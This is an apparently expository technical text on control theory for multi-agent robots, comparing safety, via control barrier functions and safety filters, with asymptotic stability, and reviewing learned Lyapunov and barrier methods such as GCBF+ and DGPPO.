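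## Why can agents be safe without being stable, or stable without being safe?

Two examples small enough to solve by hand show that a closed loop can have state-wise safety without asymptotic stability, or the reverse.

### Two counterexamples

Two drones should fly level, and their altitudes may differ by at most 1 m. Suppose their policies make the difference $x$, in metres, follow

$$\dot x = x - x^3.$$

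At $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ the rate of change is zero, so no trajectory can cross either limit. The interval $[-1, 1]$ is forward invariant, so the drones are safe from every permitted start. Near $x = 0$, however, the cubic term is negligible and $\dot x \approx x$, so small errors grow. A difference of 1 cm grows to 90 cm in 5.3 seconds and then approaches 1 m. Level flight is a repelling equilibrium, and the two limits of the permitted range are attracting equilibria.

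For the opposite case, take a vehicle that follows a leader moving at constant speed. The desired gap is 1 m and the minimum is 0.5 m. The gap error $z$, the gap minus 1 m, follows

$$\ddot z = -z - 0.2\,\dot z.$$

The eigenvalues are $-0.1 \pm 0.995i$. Both have negative real parts, so $z = 0$ is exponentially stable from every starting state. But if the follower starts 2 m behind the leader at the same speed, it closes in and overshoots. After 3.2 seconds $z$ reaches $-0.73$, a gap of 0.27 m. The gap is below the allowed minimum from about 2.4 to 4.0 seconds, then converges to 1 m without breaking the limit again.

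Raising the damping coefficient from 0.2 to 2 removes the overshoot, so the gap shrinks from 2 m to 1 m without dropping below 1 m. Both versions are exponentially stable, but only the one with higher damping is safe from this starting state.

### How far stability goes towards safety

One can reply that the follower started too far from the desired state. If the desired state lies strictly inside the safe set, Lyapunov stability gives some safety. For any $\varepsilon$ smaller than the distance from the desired state to the nearest unsafe state, there is a $\delta$ such that every trajectory starting within $\delta$ of the desired state stays safe forever.

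A Lyapunov function gives a lower bound on the size of this region. For the follower, the energy $V = (z^2 + \dot z^2)/2$ satisfies $\dot V = -0.2\,\dot z^2 \le 0$, so $V$ never rises and each sublevel set $\{V \le c\}$ is forward invariant. The largest one that fits inside the safe set $z \ge -0.5$ has $c = 0.125$. It covers every start with $z^2 + \dot z^2 \le 0.25$, including a start at equal speeds with a gap of up to 1.5 m. Inside this set, $V$ proves both safety and stability.

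The start at 2 m lies outside the set, so the stability proof doesn't establish whether it is safe. The energy function also excludes some safe starts, since with equal speeds the follower stays at or above the minimum gap from any starting gap between 0.5 m and about 1.69 m. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the agents will start in a sublevel set that contains no unsafe state, and stay in it after disturbances.

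### The barrier condition and the safety filter

A barrier function proves safety without reference to any desired state. Let the agents' joint motion follow $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ stacks all their inputs, and let $h$ be non-negative exactly on the safe set. Then $h$ is a control barrier function if at every safe state some input satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

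The left side is $\dot h$. The function $\alpha$ is strictly increasing with $\alpha(0) = 0$, and the simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = ah$ for some $a > 0$. The condition then gives $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-at}$, so $h$ never becomes negative if $h(0) \ge 0$. It allows $h$ to decrease quickly far from the boundary, but $h$ cannot decrease on the boundary itself.

The drones meet this condition. Setting $h = 1 - x^2$ gives $\dot h = -2x^2 h \ge -2h$ on the permitted interval. The certificate is valid even though level flight is unstable, because it only limits how fast the drones may approach the edge.

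Engineers often enforce the barrier condition with a safety filter between the policy and the motors. Given the nominal input $u_{\text{nom}}$ that a trained or hand-written joint policy proposes, the filter solves

$$\min_u \ \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h^{\top}(f + gu) \ge -\alpha(h).$$

This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in $u$. If the nominal input satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it adds the smallest correction that makes the constraint hold with equality.

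A team needs one such constraint for every pair of agents, and these constraints could conflict. Reis and Aguiar (2024) prove in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* that a program with several barriers always has a solution if the system has no drift, meaning that the agents stand still whenever their input is zero. Stopping then satisfies every constraint. Robots that control their acceleration can't stop instantly, so their $h$ has to include speed, for example through the stopping distance.

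The program compares inputs only at the present instant. It contains no term for progress towards the goal, and stopping is an acceptable solution.

### Two robots that want to swap places

Two robots stand on a line at $x_1 = -3$ and $x_2 = 3$ and want to exchange positions. They control their velocities and must stay at least 1 m apart, so $h = x_2 - x_1 - 1$. Each robot's nominal velocity is the signed distance to its goal:

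$$u_1 = 3 - x_1, \qquad u_2 = -3 - x_2.$$

With $\alpha(h) = h$, the barrier condition $u_1 - u_2 \le h$ limits how fast the gap closes. At the start, the robots propose $+6$ and $-6$, a closing speed of 12, but the limit is 5. The filter splits the correction equally and returns $+2.5$ and $-2.5$.

From then on the gap shrinks as fast as the filter permits. The remaining margin is $h = 5e^{-t}$, about 3 cm after five seconds. In the limit the robots stand at $-0.5$ and $+0.5$. There they propose $+3.5$ and $-3.5$, but the permitted closing speed is zero, so the filter returns 0 for both and the robots are safe but stuck.

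On a line, no controller could do better, because the robots cannot pass each other. Now suppose they move in a plane, and let $r$ be the position of robot 2 relative to robot 1. It starts at $(6, 0)$, should reach $(-6, 0)$, and must stay out of the disc $\lVert r \rVert < 1$. If the robots approach exactly head-on, they end in the same deadlock at $r = (1, 0)$, even though they have room to go around each other.

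A small sideways push frees them. Suppose that at contact $r$ makes an angle $\theta$ with the original line. The filter removes only the part of the relative velocity that would bring the robots closer, and what remains turns $r$ at the rate

$$\dot\theta = 6\sin\theta.$$

If $\theta$ starts at 0 it stays there, but any other angle grows. Starting from 0.01 radians, about 1 cm of sideways offset, the robots are side by side after 0.9 seconds. Once $\theta$ passes about 100°, the filter no longer intervenes and both robots drive to their goals. The deadlock is a saddle point because trajectories approach it along the head-on direction and leave it sideways.

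This escape depends on the symmetry of the policies. Suppose the robots instead correct sideways errors eight times as strongly as lengthwise ones, as vehicles that hold their lanes tightly might. The angle then follows

$$\dot\theta = \sin\theta\,(6 - 7\cos\theta),$$

which is negative for every angle between 0 and 31°. A push of 20° now fades, and the robots slide back to the deadlock. Only a push beyond 31° frees them. At contact, the change from repelling to attracting occurs when the sideways gain is seven times the lengthwise gain.

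### When undesired equilibria attract

The first clear account of attracting deadlocks concerned a slightly different controller. This controller minimizes $\lVert u \rVert^2 + p\,w^2$ subject to a hard barrier condition and a soft decrease condition on a Lyapunov function, $\dot V \le -\gamma(V) + w$, where $\gamma$ is an increasing function with $\gamma(0) = 0$. The slack $w$ keeps the program solvable when safety and progress conflict, and $p$ sets the penalty for using it. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) shows that the slack also allows the system to stop where $V$ is still large.

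Their example is a velocity-controlled robot in the plane with $V = (6x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ and a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at $(0, 3)$. The robot can come to rest at $(0, 4.5)$, directly behind the obstacle as seen from the goal. It fails to reach the goal even when it starts at $(4, 4)$, well away from the obstacle.

At the trap, the level curve of $V$ bends more sharply than the obstacle. A step along the obstacle in either direction therefore raises $V$, and the controller steers the agent back. Reis and colleagues express this using $H_V$ and $H_h$, the matrices of second derivatives of $V$ and $h$. With $\nabla V = c\,\nabla h$ at the resting point, the point attracts if $H_V - cH_h$ is positive definite.

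The condition as printed is stricter than necessary. In the example, $c = 3$ and the matrix is diagonal with entries 3 and $-2$, so it is not positive definite, yet the point is attracting. Only the entry 3, which corresponds to the direction along the obstacle, matters, because the barrier condition already controls motion towards and away from the obstacle.

Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, classify this controller's equilibria by location and remove some of them by modifying the controller. The modified version starts from a nominal controller that already makes $V$ decrease and uses the quadratic program only to correct it.

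An example is $\dot x = x + u$ in the plane, with $V = \lVert x \rVert^2/2$ and $\gamma(V) = V$. Without obstacles, the original program stops the robot at a distance of $\sqrt{2/p}$ from the goal, which is 1.41 for $p = 1$ and still 0.14 for $p = 100$. Under the modified program, with the nominal controller $u = -2x$, the robot reaches the goal exactly for every $p$. But if there is a disc-shaped obstacle of radius 2 centered at $(0, 4)$, a robot that approaches from directly behind it gets stuck at $(0, 6)$ even under the modified program, whatever the value of $p$.

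| Undesired resting point | Softened program | Modified program | Safety filter alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the safe set | Possible | None | None |
| On the boundary, where $\nabla h^{\top} g = 0$ | Possible | None | None |
| On the boundary, where $\nabla h^{\top} g \neq 0$ | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The last column comes from Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. They assume a nominal controller that brings every start to the desired state, and a barrier condition that some input can satisfy strictly at each safe state. Write $\tilde f(x)$ for the motion under the nominal controller. If the filter weights all inputs equally, $x_*$ is an undesired equilibrium exactly when

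$$h(x_*) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde f(x_*) = \delta\, g(x_*)g(x_*)^{\top}\nabla h(x_*) \ \text{ for some } \delta < 0.$$

This equation means that the nominal motion points out of the safe set in exactly the direction that the filter cancels. The robots on the line satisfy it, with nominal velocities $(3.5, -3.5)$, a gradient of $h$ of $(-1, 1)$, and $\delta = -3.5$.

The function $\alpha$ does not appear in the equation, so changing it makes the robots slow down earlier or later but leaves the deadlock in place. Replacing $h$ with another barrier function for the same safe set doesn't remove the deadlock either. A different nominal controller, safe set or weighting of the inputs can move or remove an undesired equilibrium.

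Even a convex safe set without any obstacle can contain a trap. Mestres and colleagues take a velocity-controlled robot in a disc of radius $\sqrt{10}$ centred at $(0, 2)$, with nominal velocity

$$\tilde f(x) = (-5x_1 + 8x_2,\ -2x_1 + 3x_2).$$

Both eigenvalues are $-1$, so without the disc every trajectory reaches the origin, but some travel far out first. At $(3, 3)$, on the edge of the disc, the nominal velocity $(9, 3)$ points straight outwards. The filter cancels it completely, which creates an attracting equilibrium at that point.

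Changing the nominal controller may not be enough to remove the traps. In one analysis, a linear system with a curved obstacle has an attracting trap under every stabilizing linear controller, though a nonlinear one might avoid it. Agents caught in such traps come to rest right beside the unsafe states, and Reis and Aguiar warn that this pushes designers towards very conservative safety margins.

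### Safe agents that run away or go in circles

A filtered system can also fail to settle anywhere. For example, suppose a cart with position $x$, speed $v$ and controlled acceleration must obey the safety rule $v \ge x - 1$. Resting at the origin satisfies the rule. But a cart that starts at $x = 2$ must move forward at a speed of at least 1, which increases its position and therefore the required speed. Under any controller that obeys the rule, $x \ge 1 + e^t$ after $t$ seconds, which is more than 149 after five seconds.

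Although the rule is artificial, Mestres and colleagues show that every linear system with fewer inputs than state variables has some safe set that causes the same problem. They also show that if the boundary of the safe set is bounded and $\alpha(h) = ah$, then for any bounded set of safe starting states, a large enough $a$ keeps the trajectories bounded.

When the state has two dimensions, a large $a$ also rules out limit cycles, which are closed orbits that the system repeats forever. The paper gives a counterexample in three dimensions, with a sphere of radius 1 centred at $(2, 0, 0)$. The nominal motion approaches the origin at rate 1 along the first axis and rate 6 perpendicular to it, while rotating around that axis. For every choice of $\alpha$, the filtered system has a closed orbit on the far side of the sphere, a circle at $x_1 = 2.4$ that takes 6.3 seconds per lap.

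In this example the orbit repels nearby states. A state on the sphere with $x_1 > 2.4$ slides to $(3, 0, 0)$ and stays there, while one with $x_1 < 2.4$ slides around the sphere towards the origin. The orbit therefore separates the starting points on the sphere that get stuck from those that reach the origin, and a designer who looks only for resting points would miss this boundary. Two robots moving in a plane already have a four-dimensional joint state, so the two-dimensional guarantee does not cover them in general.

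### Why obstacles rule out global stability

Better tuning removes only some of these failures. When a bounded obstacle makes a hole in the safe region, no continuous, time-invariant feedback can keep the system safe and also bring it from every safe starting point to one asymptotically stable state. Tan and Dimarogonas trace this limit to Koditschek and Rimon's 1990 work on robot navigation.

1. Suppose such a feedback exists, and that the closed loop has a unique trajectory from each start. Draw a closed loop of safe starting positions around the obstacle.
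2. Let all these starts move for a time $t$. Trajectories depend continuously on where they begin, so the moved points still form a closed curve. Since every trajectory is safe, the curve never crosses the obstacle.
3. Choose a small disc around the goal that contains no part of the obstacle. By Lyapunov stability there is a smaller disc from which no trajectory leaves the first one. Each start on the curve enters the smaller disc at some time, and so do its close neighbours. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the curve, so after some common deadline the whole curve lies in the first disc.
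4. The curve has now moved from around the obstacle to a place beside it without crossing it. This is impossible, just as one cannot take a closed rubber band off an endless post without cutting it.

In three dimensions, the same argument works with a closed surface around a ball-shaped obstacle instead of a curve, because a curve can slip over the ball and the surface cannot.

Agents that must avoid each other also create holes in the set of safe joint states. If two robots in an empty plane must stay at least 1 m apart, the safe states in which robot 2 is somewhere on a circle around robot 1 form a closed curve that can't be shrunk to a point without passing through unsafe states. No continuous, time-invariant joint policy can therefore safely bring every safe start to one asymptotically stable pair of positions. A feedforward neural network with the usual activation functions is such a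 policy, so more training doesn't remove this restriction.

The shape of the safe region also determines whether there must be a resting point. This depends on the region's Euler characteristic, which in the plane is 1 for a disc and falls by 1 with each hole. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (De Sa and Ames, 2026) proves that if a bounded safe region with a smooth boundary has a nonzero Euler characteristic, every continuous motion that points inwards or along the boundary has a resting point. A round arena with two obstacles has an Euler characteristic of $-1$, so any safe continuous controller has a resting point there, whatever its goal. With one obstacle the Euler characteristic is 0, and a robot could circle the obstacle for ever.

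Their proof builds on the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, which also relates the number of saddles to the number of attracting points. In the plane, each attracting point contributes $+1$ and each saddle $-1$, and the sum must equal the Euler characteristic, which is $0$ for an arena with one obstacle. The goal contributes $+1$, so the undesired equilibria must sum to $-1$. If they are all saddles or attracting points, there is always one more saddle than there are undesired attracting points. Mestres and colleagues reach the same result by following trajectories.

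The robots that swap places obey this rule in their relative position $r$. They have one saddle when the gains are equal. The strong sideways gain gives them a trap at 0° and a saddle 31° to either side. A traffic rule such as "keep right" does not help if the robots implement it as a continuous sideways push that depends on $r$, because the push only moves the saddle.

### Ways around the limit

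A designer can accept almost-global convergence, in which the starts that fail form a set of measure zero, so a start drawn at random succeeds with probability 1. Mestres and colleagues obtain this for linear systems with two state variables, one input and a circular obstacle, where the only undesired equilibrium is a saddle, provided that $\alpha$ is steep enough to exclude limit cycles. Starts near the failing set take longer, but often not by much. For the robots with equal gains, each tenfold reduction in the offset at contact adds only 0.4 seconds. Random noise in the agents' actions also dislodges them from a saddle, but it helps much less against a trap 31° wide on each side.

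Hybrid control adds a discrete memory. The robots store a choice, "pass on the left" or "pass on the right", and change it only when the other side has become clearly better. Two almost identical starts can now lead to different choices, which breaks the curve in step 2. Without the memory, a switch at the head-on line could flip back and forth with every measurement error.

Steps 2 and 4 also hold for feedback that depends on time, provided it still varies continuously with the state, so the argument rules out any such controller that brings the whole curve near the goal by a common deadline. It does not rule out controllers under which trajectories from every starting point eventually arrive but some take arbitrarily long. Tan and Dimarogonas listed hybrid control and time-varying barrier functions as open problems for combining safety with global or almost-global convergence.

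### When one function proves both

A Lyapunov–barrier function is a single certificate that proves both stability and safety. The follower's energy function already served as one on a small set. Mestres and colleagues show that if the safe set is a sublevel set of a Lyapunov function $V$ of the nominal system, with $h = c - V$, the filter never intervenes on that set and undesired equilibria cannot occur. However, the agents have to start inside the set. For the swapping robots with equal gains, the natural $V$ is the squared distance of $r$ from its target. The obstacle begins 5 m from the target and the robots start 12 m from the target, so any sublevel set that avoids the obstacle excludes their starting position, and the certificate does not cover the swap.

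A better function may cover more starting states, and converse theorems, which prove that a stable system has a Lyapunov function, determine how much more. For a closed-loop system with unique trajectories, let $W$ be the set of starting states from which the system converges to an asymptotically stable state without ever touching a closed unsafe set. $W$ is forward invariant, and it is open because when a trajectory keeps some distance from the unsafe set, nearby trajectories do too.

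The classical converse theorems from the 1950s then apply to the system on $W$. They prove that a smooth function exists that is zero at the desired state, decreases along every other trajectory in $W$ and grows without limit towards the edge of $W$, but they do not give a formula for it. Any closed and bounded set of starts inside $W$ fits into one of the function's sublevel sets, which is forward invariant and contains no unsafe state. So a Lyapunov–barrier function exists for exactly those starts from which the agents arrive safely. For the follower at equal speeds, such a function can cover gaps up to any value below 1.69 m, compared with 1.5 m for the energy function.

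Around a bounded obstacle, $W$ can never be the whole safe region, so a search for one smooth certificate over the whole region must fail. For the robots in the plane, a plausible candidate is

$$V(r) = \frac{\lVert r - r^* \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert - 1}, \qquad r^* = (-6, 0).$$

$V$ is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and infinite at contact and far away. But at $r = (8, 0)$, where the robots are 8 m apart and facing each other, its gradient is zero, so no choice of velocities makes $V$ decrease there. A larger neural network would move this point but could not eliminate it.

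Reis and Aguiar therefore propose a weaker condition, compatibility. A Lyapunov function is compatible with a set of barriers if the resulting controller has no attracting equilibrium except the function's minimum. Saddle points can remain, so the topological limit does not rule out compatibility.

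## How are cooperating agents trained to be both safe and stable?

Researchers have tried four ways to train teams of agents to be safe and stable. Each method builds a different property into training, and researchers only test for the others.

| Route | What training aims to build in | What only tests can show |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov constraint | A decreasing Lyapunov function on sampled data | Safety |
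| Stabilizing policy class | Convergence, for any network parameters | Safety |
| Learned barrier function | The barrier condition on sampled states | Arrival at the goal |
| Deadlock handling on top of a barrier | The barrier condition and a way out of stalls | Whether every agent arrives |

### Rewarding a decrease in the Lyapunov function

The simplest use of a Lyapunov function changes only the reward. The designer picks a candidate $V$, such as half the squared error, and adds a bonus to the agents' reward whenever $V$ falls. This method, called Lyapunov reward shaping, gives agents feedback at every step instead of only at the goal. A shaped reward does not guarantee stability, because the learner maximizes the discounted sum of rewards, which can be high even while $V$ rises.

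Take again the unstable system $\dot x = x + u$ with cost $x^2/4 + u^2$, discounted by $e^{-2t}$. Its optimal controller was $u = -x/2$, under which the error grows. Now let $V = x^2/2$ and pay a bonus of $k$ for each unit by which $V$ falls, with an equal penalty for each unit by which it rises. Integrating by parts shows that the discounted bonus amounts to a constant plus an extra running cost of $kx^2$. The optimal controller becomes

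$$u = -\sqrt{\tfrac14 + k}\;x,$$

which stabilizes the system only if $k > 0.75$. With $k = 0.5$ the error still doubles every 5.2 seconds, although the agent pays for every rise in $V$. With $k = 2$ the error halves every 1.4 seconds. The learning curve looks equally good in both cases.

A common variant, potential-based shaping, corrects the bonus for the discount so that shaping does not change which policy is best. In the example, the corrected bonus is $-k(\dot V - 2V)$. Its discounted sum is $kV(x_0)$ for every controller under which $V$ grows more slowly than $e^{2t}$. The bonus may speed up learning, but the best controller is still the unstable one for any $k$. To use $V$ as a certificate, someone has to check that it decreases along the trajectories of the finished closed loop.

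### Lyapunov conditions as training constraints

Another approach is to constrain the learner to make $V$ decrease. *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee* (Yao, Han and Yin, 2024) does this for industrial plants made up of interacting subsystems, extending a 2020 theorem for a single controller. Each subsystem has its own actor, a network that chooses actions, and its own critic, a network that estimates the discounted future cost. The cost $C$ is the squared distance from a reference state.

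Each critic also serves as a local Lyapunov function $L^i$. Their sum $L$ has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(s_{k+1}) - L(s_k)\big] \le -\alpha_3\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(s_k)\big]$$

for some constant $\alpha_3 > 0$. To check this, the controllers don't need to share their states. For every sampled transition, controller $i$ computes one number,

$$m^i = L^i(s^i_{k+1}) - L^i(s^i_k) + \alpha_3\, C^i(s^i_k),$$

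and sends it to the others. The constraint holds if these numbers add up to zero or less on average. If three subsystems report $-0.4$, $-0.3$ and $+0.5$, the team passes with $-0.2$, although the last subsystem misses its own target. If the total is positive, each controller puts more weight on lowering its own $L^i$. After training, the controllers exchange nothing.

The theorem assumes that the closed loop settles into a single long-run distribution of states and that each $L^i$ lies between two positive multiples of $C^i$. If the decrease condition also holds on average over the long run, the expected cost converges to zero, which is a form of mean-square stability.

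This theorem is weaker than it looks. In the long run, the distribution of states stops changing, so the average of $L$ stops changing too, and the left side of the condition is zero. The condition can then hold only if the long-run cost is already zero, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove.

The constraint is more useful on the recorded data, which include the approach to the reference state. The tests used a discount factor of 0.95 and $\alpha_3 = 0.5$. With an accurate critic, a constant error fails the constraint, while an error that shrinks steadily by at least 2.4% per step passes. Over a 500-step episode under one fixed policy, the changes in $L$ telescope, so the constraint limits the total cost to $2L(s_0)$ on average, but it doesn't rule out drift after the episode ends.

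Yao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical plant with two reactors and a separator, which returns part of its output to the first reactor. Each controller measured the temperature and two concentrations in its own vessel and set the heating rate there. In five training runs of about 1,600 episodes, the accumulated cost dropped quickly and then levelled off. From 100 random starting states, the plant approached the reference state within about an hour of simulated time and stayed close to it. With disturbances 100 times as large, the trajectories were noisier, but their average still generally converged. The trained controllers had moderate overshoot and settled faster than a predictive controller based on a first-principles model of the plant.

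Because the simulation never stops disturbing the plant, these results are evidence of practical stability at most. The method also has no constraints on the state. In training, a reactor that briefly overheats on its way to the reference state incurs only a temporary penalty, but in a real plant the overheating could cause an accident.

### Policies that can only stabilize

In *Distributed Control of Network Systems in the Space of Stabilizing Graph Neural Network Policies*, Cao and Furieri (2025) restrict the learner to policies that stabilize the team whatever the neural network's parameters are, so they do not need to check whether training has met a stability constraint.

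The method starts from a team that simple local controllers already stabilize, and from a model that predicts the next state. The difference between the observed and the predicted state is the disturbance $w_t$, and the starting state counts as $w_0$. The learned policy adds an input with a separate magnitude and direction:

$$u_t = |\mathcal{M}_t(w_0, \ldots, w_t)|\; D_t, \qquad |D_t| \le 1.$$

The magnitude $\mathcal{M}$ depends only on the disturbances and must fade when they do. The direction $D_t$ can be any function of what the agents observe. Both use graph neural networks, which compute each agent's output by combining messages from its neighbours. All agents use the same weights, so the policy works for teams of any size.

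The stability proof assumes that the disturbances have finite total size, meaning that $\sum_t |w_t|^p$ is finite for some $p$. Since $\mathcal{M}$ is stable, its outputs also have finite total size, and so do the inputs, which are never larger than these outputs. The pre-stabilized team turns these inputs and disturbances into states of finite total size, which must converge to zero. A steady wind violates the assumption because this sum grows without limit.

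This guarantee doesn't cover safety. Suppose an agent's error follows $x_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + u_{t-1}$ from $x_0 = 1$, with no further disturbance, and the learned input $u_t$ has magnitude $2 \times 0.8^t$. An untrained network might always choose the direction $+1$. The error would then rise to 2.85 after two steps before falling to 0.08 after twenty. Without the learned input, the error would never exceed 1, so the learned input would make the agent hit an obstacle at 2 that it would avoid under the simple controller alone.

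Adding a safety filter can remove the stability guarantee. To keep apart the two robots assigned to swap places on a line, the filter must cancel 3.5 m/s of each robot's proposed velocity forever. Summed over time, this correction is infinite, so the combined controller falls outside the stabilizing class.

Cao and Furieri also prove a bound on how far the trajectories can change when communication links or network weights change. The bound is loose, and it stays above zero even when nothing changes, because the policy chooses its directions at random. In the proof, they also treat a limit on the size of the system's response as a limit on the difference between two responses, which requires an additional assumption for nonlinear systems. Stability does not depend on the bound, because any graph neural network of this type with finite weights leaves the magnitude stable.

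In the experiments, agents moving in a two-dimensional plane had to reach random goals. They trained as a team of five with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much one update can change the policy. The table gives the average total reward over 100 random tests. Without the stability structure, the method is equivalent to InforMARL, a 2023 algorithm that also uses graph neural networks.

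| Agents in the test | Full method | Without the stability structure | With a critic that ignores the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 274.1 | 203.5 | 150.0 |
| 7 | 371.2 | 267.2 | 191.0 |
| 10 | 502.9 | 351.6 | 246.0 |

The total reward rises mainly because more agents earn rewards. The reward per agent falls from 54.8 with five agents to 50.3 with ten for the full method, and from 40.7 to 35.2 for InforMARL. Even before training, the full method brought teams of one to ten agents to rest, whereas the trained InforMARL policy kept oscillating around the goal.

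The reward subtracts 5 for a collision and adds 5 for reaching a goal, so a higher total does not necessarily mean fewer collisions. Cao and Furieri do not report a collision rate.

They also use "stability" in a different sense when they say that PPO avoids large policy changes "to improve training stability". As in much of the reinforcement-learning literature, the phrase refers to smooth learning curves. A learner could converge smoothly to the controller $u = -x/2$ from the first example, even though the error under that controller grows without limit.

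### Learning a barrier along with the policy

Barrier methods build in safety instead, and usually rely on a simple goal-seeking controller to bring agents to their goals. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy and a barrier function together for each agent. Each barrier $h_i$ depends only on the agent's own state and its observation of nearby agents.

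The loss function penalizes a low $h_i$ at permitted starting states, a high $h_i$ at dangerous states, and values of $\dot h_i + \alpha(h_i)$ below a small margin where $h_i \ge 0$. A further term, weighted by 0.1, penalizes actions that differ from those of a standard goal-seeking controller.

If the barrier conditions hold for every agent at every state, no agent ever enters the dangerous set. But $\dot h_i$ depends on how agent $i$'s neighbours move, so each agent relies on the others to keep to their learned behaviour. Qin and colleagues describe the barrier as a contract among agents.

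The agents trained in groups of eight and were tested in groups of up to 1,024, with the additional agents using copies of the trained networks. During tests, if an agent's planned action violated the barrier condition, the agent could adjust it by gradient descent. A simulation with 32 drones took about 200 seconds, while Qin and colleagues estimate that an earlier hand-designed method would need more than 70 hours.

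The researchers say their method can't guarantee 100% safety, because the barrier conditions may fail in states outside the training data. Their statistical bound on such failures applies to trajectories from the training distribution, but a new policy changes which states the agents visit. They therefore collect new data with each updated policy, until the training distribution and the new policy's distribution are nearly the same.

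### One barrier for any number of agents

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So et al., 2024) proves that one graph control barrier function can certify safety for a team of any size. The function takes an agent and its neighbours as input. A neighbour's influence must fade to zero at the edge of sensing range so that the function doesn't jump when a neighbour enters that range. If every agent satisfies the barrier condition in every relevant joint state, a team that starts inside the certified set stays safe.

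The theorem requires the condition to hold even when an agent has many more neighbours than it could have in a small training group. In the planar tests, agents had to stay at least 0.1 apart and could sense others within 0.5. At that spacing, an agent can have more than 80 neighbours within range, but in a training group of eight it has at most seven.

The method labels a training state safe if running the current policy from that state for $T$ steps causes no collision. In most environments $T$ was 32, or about one second at the usual step length of 0.03 seconds. With a one-second look-ahead, the method would label the car 20 m from an obstacle at 10 m/s as safe, even though it could no longer stop in time. The look-ahead must therefore at least cover the agents' stopping time. In a test with $T = 4$, the safety rate dropped.

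The most important change from earlier work is in the action that the policy learns to imitate. Qin and colleagues, like an earlier version of GCBF+, used the goal-seeking controller's action. When the two swapping robots are 1 m apart, this action moves each robot towards the other at 3.5 m/s. The network must then either imitate the action and cause a collision, or deviate from it and incur a permanent loss. The weights in the loss function determine which happens.

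GCBF+ first passes the goal-seeking action through a safety filter that uses the current barrier function. At the contact point, the filter outputs a stop action, which a network can match without conflict between the loss terms. However, a network that imitates the filter well will also reproduce its deadlocks.

Zhang and colleagues ran each GCBF+ test with 32 random layouts and three trained policies, and counted an agent as safe only if it never collided. Qin and colleagues measured the share of time agents spent in the safe set. An agent that collides in 10 of 1,000 steps is 99% safe by that measure but unsafe in the GCBF+ tests, so safety rates from the two works are not comparable.

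With more than 1,000 agents, GCBF+ kept the safety rate above 80%, meaning that up to about 200 agents could still collide. An agent succeeds if it avoids collisions and reaches its goal. In tests with up to 128 obstacles, the success rate was above 98% for both 256 and 1,024 agents. In complex environments with nonlinear dynamics, the success rate was above 55%, compared with less than 10% for the earlier version.

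The number of agents alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The densest planar test put 1,024 agents in an 8-by-8 area, where each agent would have about 12 others in range if starting positions were random. The planar obstacle test put the same number in a 32-by-32 area, where the average would be less than one.

On real hardware, six small drones exchanged positions 32 times without a collision. If the trials were independent, this result is compatible, at the 95% level, with a collision rate of up to 9% per trial. All eight trials with static obstacles succeeded, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

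The theorems for GCBF+ and the earlier neural barrier certificates cover only safety, and goal-reaching was shown only in experiments. Zhang and colleagues did not formally verify the trained networks and say that this is difficult, "if not impossible". Their definition of goal-reaching is weaker than stability because it requires an agent to reach its goal but not to stay there.

### Safety without a goal-seeking controller

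GCBF+ requires a known model of the agents' motion and a controller that already steers them to their goals. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) introduces DGPPO, an algorithm that needs neither. It learns the task from a cost function and the barrier function from experience.

The barrier comes from a simple observation. For a fixed joint policy, define

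$$B(x) = \max_{k \ge 0}\, -h(x_k), \qquad x_0 = x,$$

which is the worst safety value that the agents will ever reach from $x$. If $B(x) \le 0$, they stay safe. After one step, the maximum covers the same future minus the present moment, so $B$ cannot have risen. Since $\alpha(B) \le 0$ wherever $B \le 0$, it follows that

$$B(x_{k+1}) - B(x_k) + \alpha(B(x_k)) \le 0,$$

and this is the discrete barrier condition.

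For example, suppose a car moving at 10 m/s is 30 m from an obstacle, and let $h$ be the distance to the obstacle. A policy that brakes at 2 m/s² stops the car 5 m short of the obstacle, so $B = -5$. A policy that brakes at 1 m/s² would need 50 m to stop the car, so $B$ is positive. Every policy has such a barrier function, but a poor policy's barrier function certifies few states as safe, so the algorithm has to improve the policy and its estimate of $B$ together.

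Each training step lowers the task cost if the barrier condition holds in the sampled states, and otherwise reduces the violation. Li and Azizan's algorithm similarly changes objective in states that no policy can keep safe. When the condition fails, Zhang and colleagues still keep the part of the cost update that does not interfere with reducing the violation, so that a violation in one state does not waste the data from all the others.

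DGPPO also prevents safety margins in some samples from cancelling out violations in others. Suppose the left side of the barrier condition is $-1$ in half of the samples and $+0.5$ in the other half. The average is $-0.25$, which looks safe although half of the samples violate the condition. DGPPO replaces negative values with zero before averaging, so the result is $0.25$. This average can be zero only if violations have probability zero.

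In tests on three simulation engines, DGPPO achieved safety rates near 100%, and its task cost matched that of methods that ignore safety. It used the same settings in every environment, whereas competing methods needed different ones for each. As with GCBF+, the theorem covers only safety and assumes an exact barrier function, while the algorithm uses a learned estimate. The cost function gives agents an incentive to leave a deadlock because it covers the whole future and not just the next correction, but no theorem shows that they will leave.

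### The epigraph form

Many constrained learning algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on safety violations that is adjusted during training. This works badly when the designer permits no violations. The multiplier grows with every violation and never shrinks, because total violation can't be negative. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods trained erratically or ended with poor policies.

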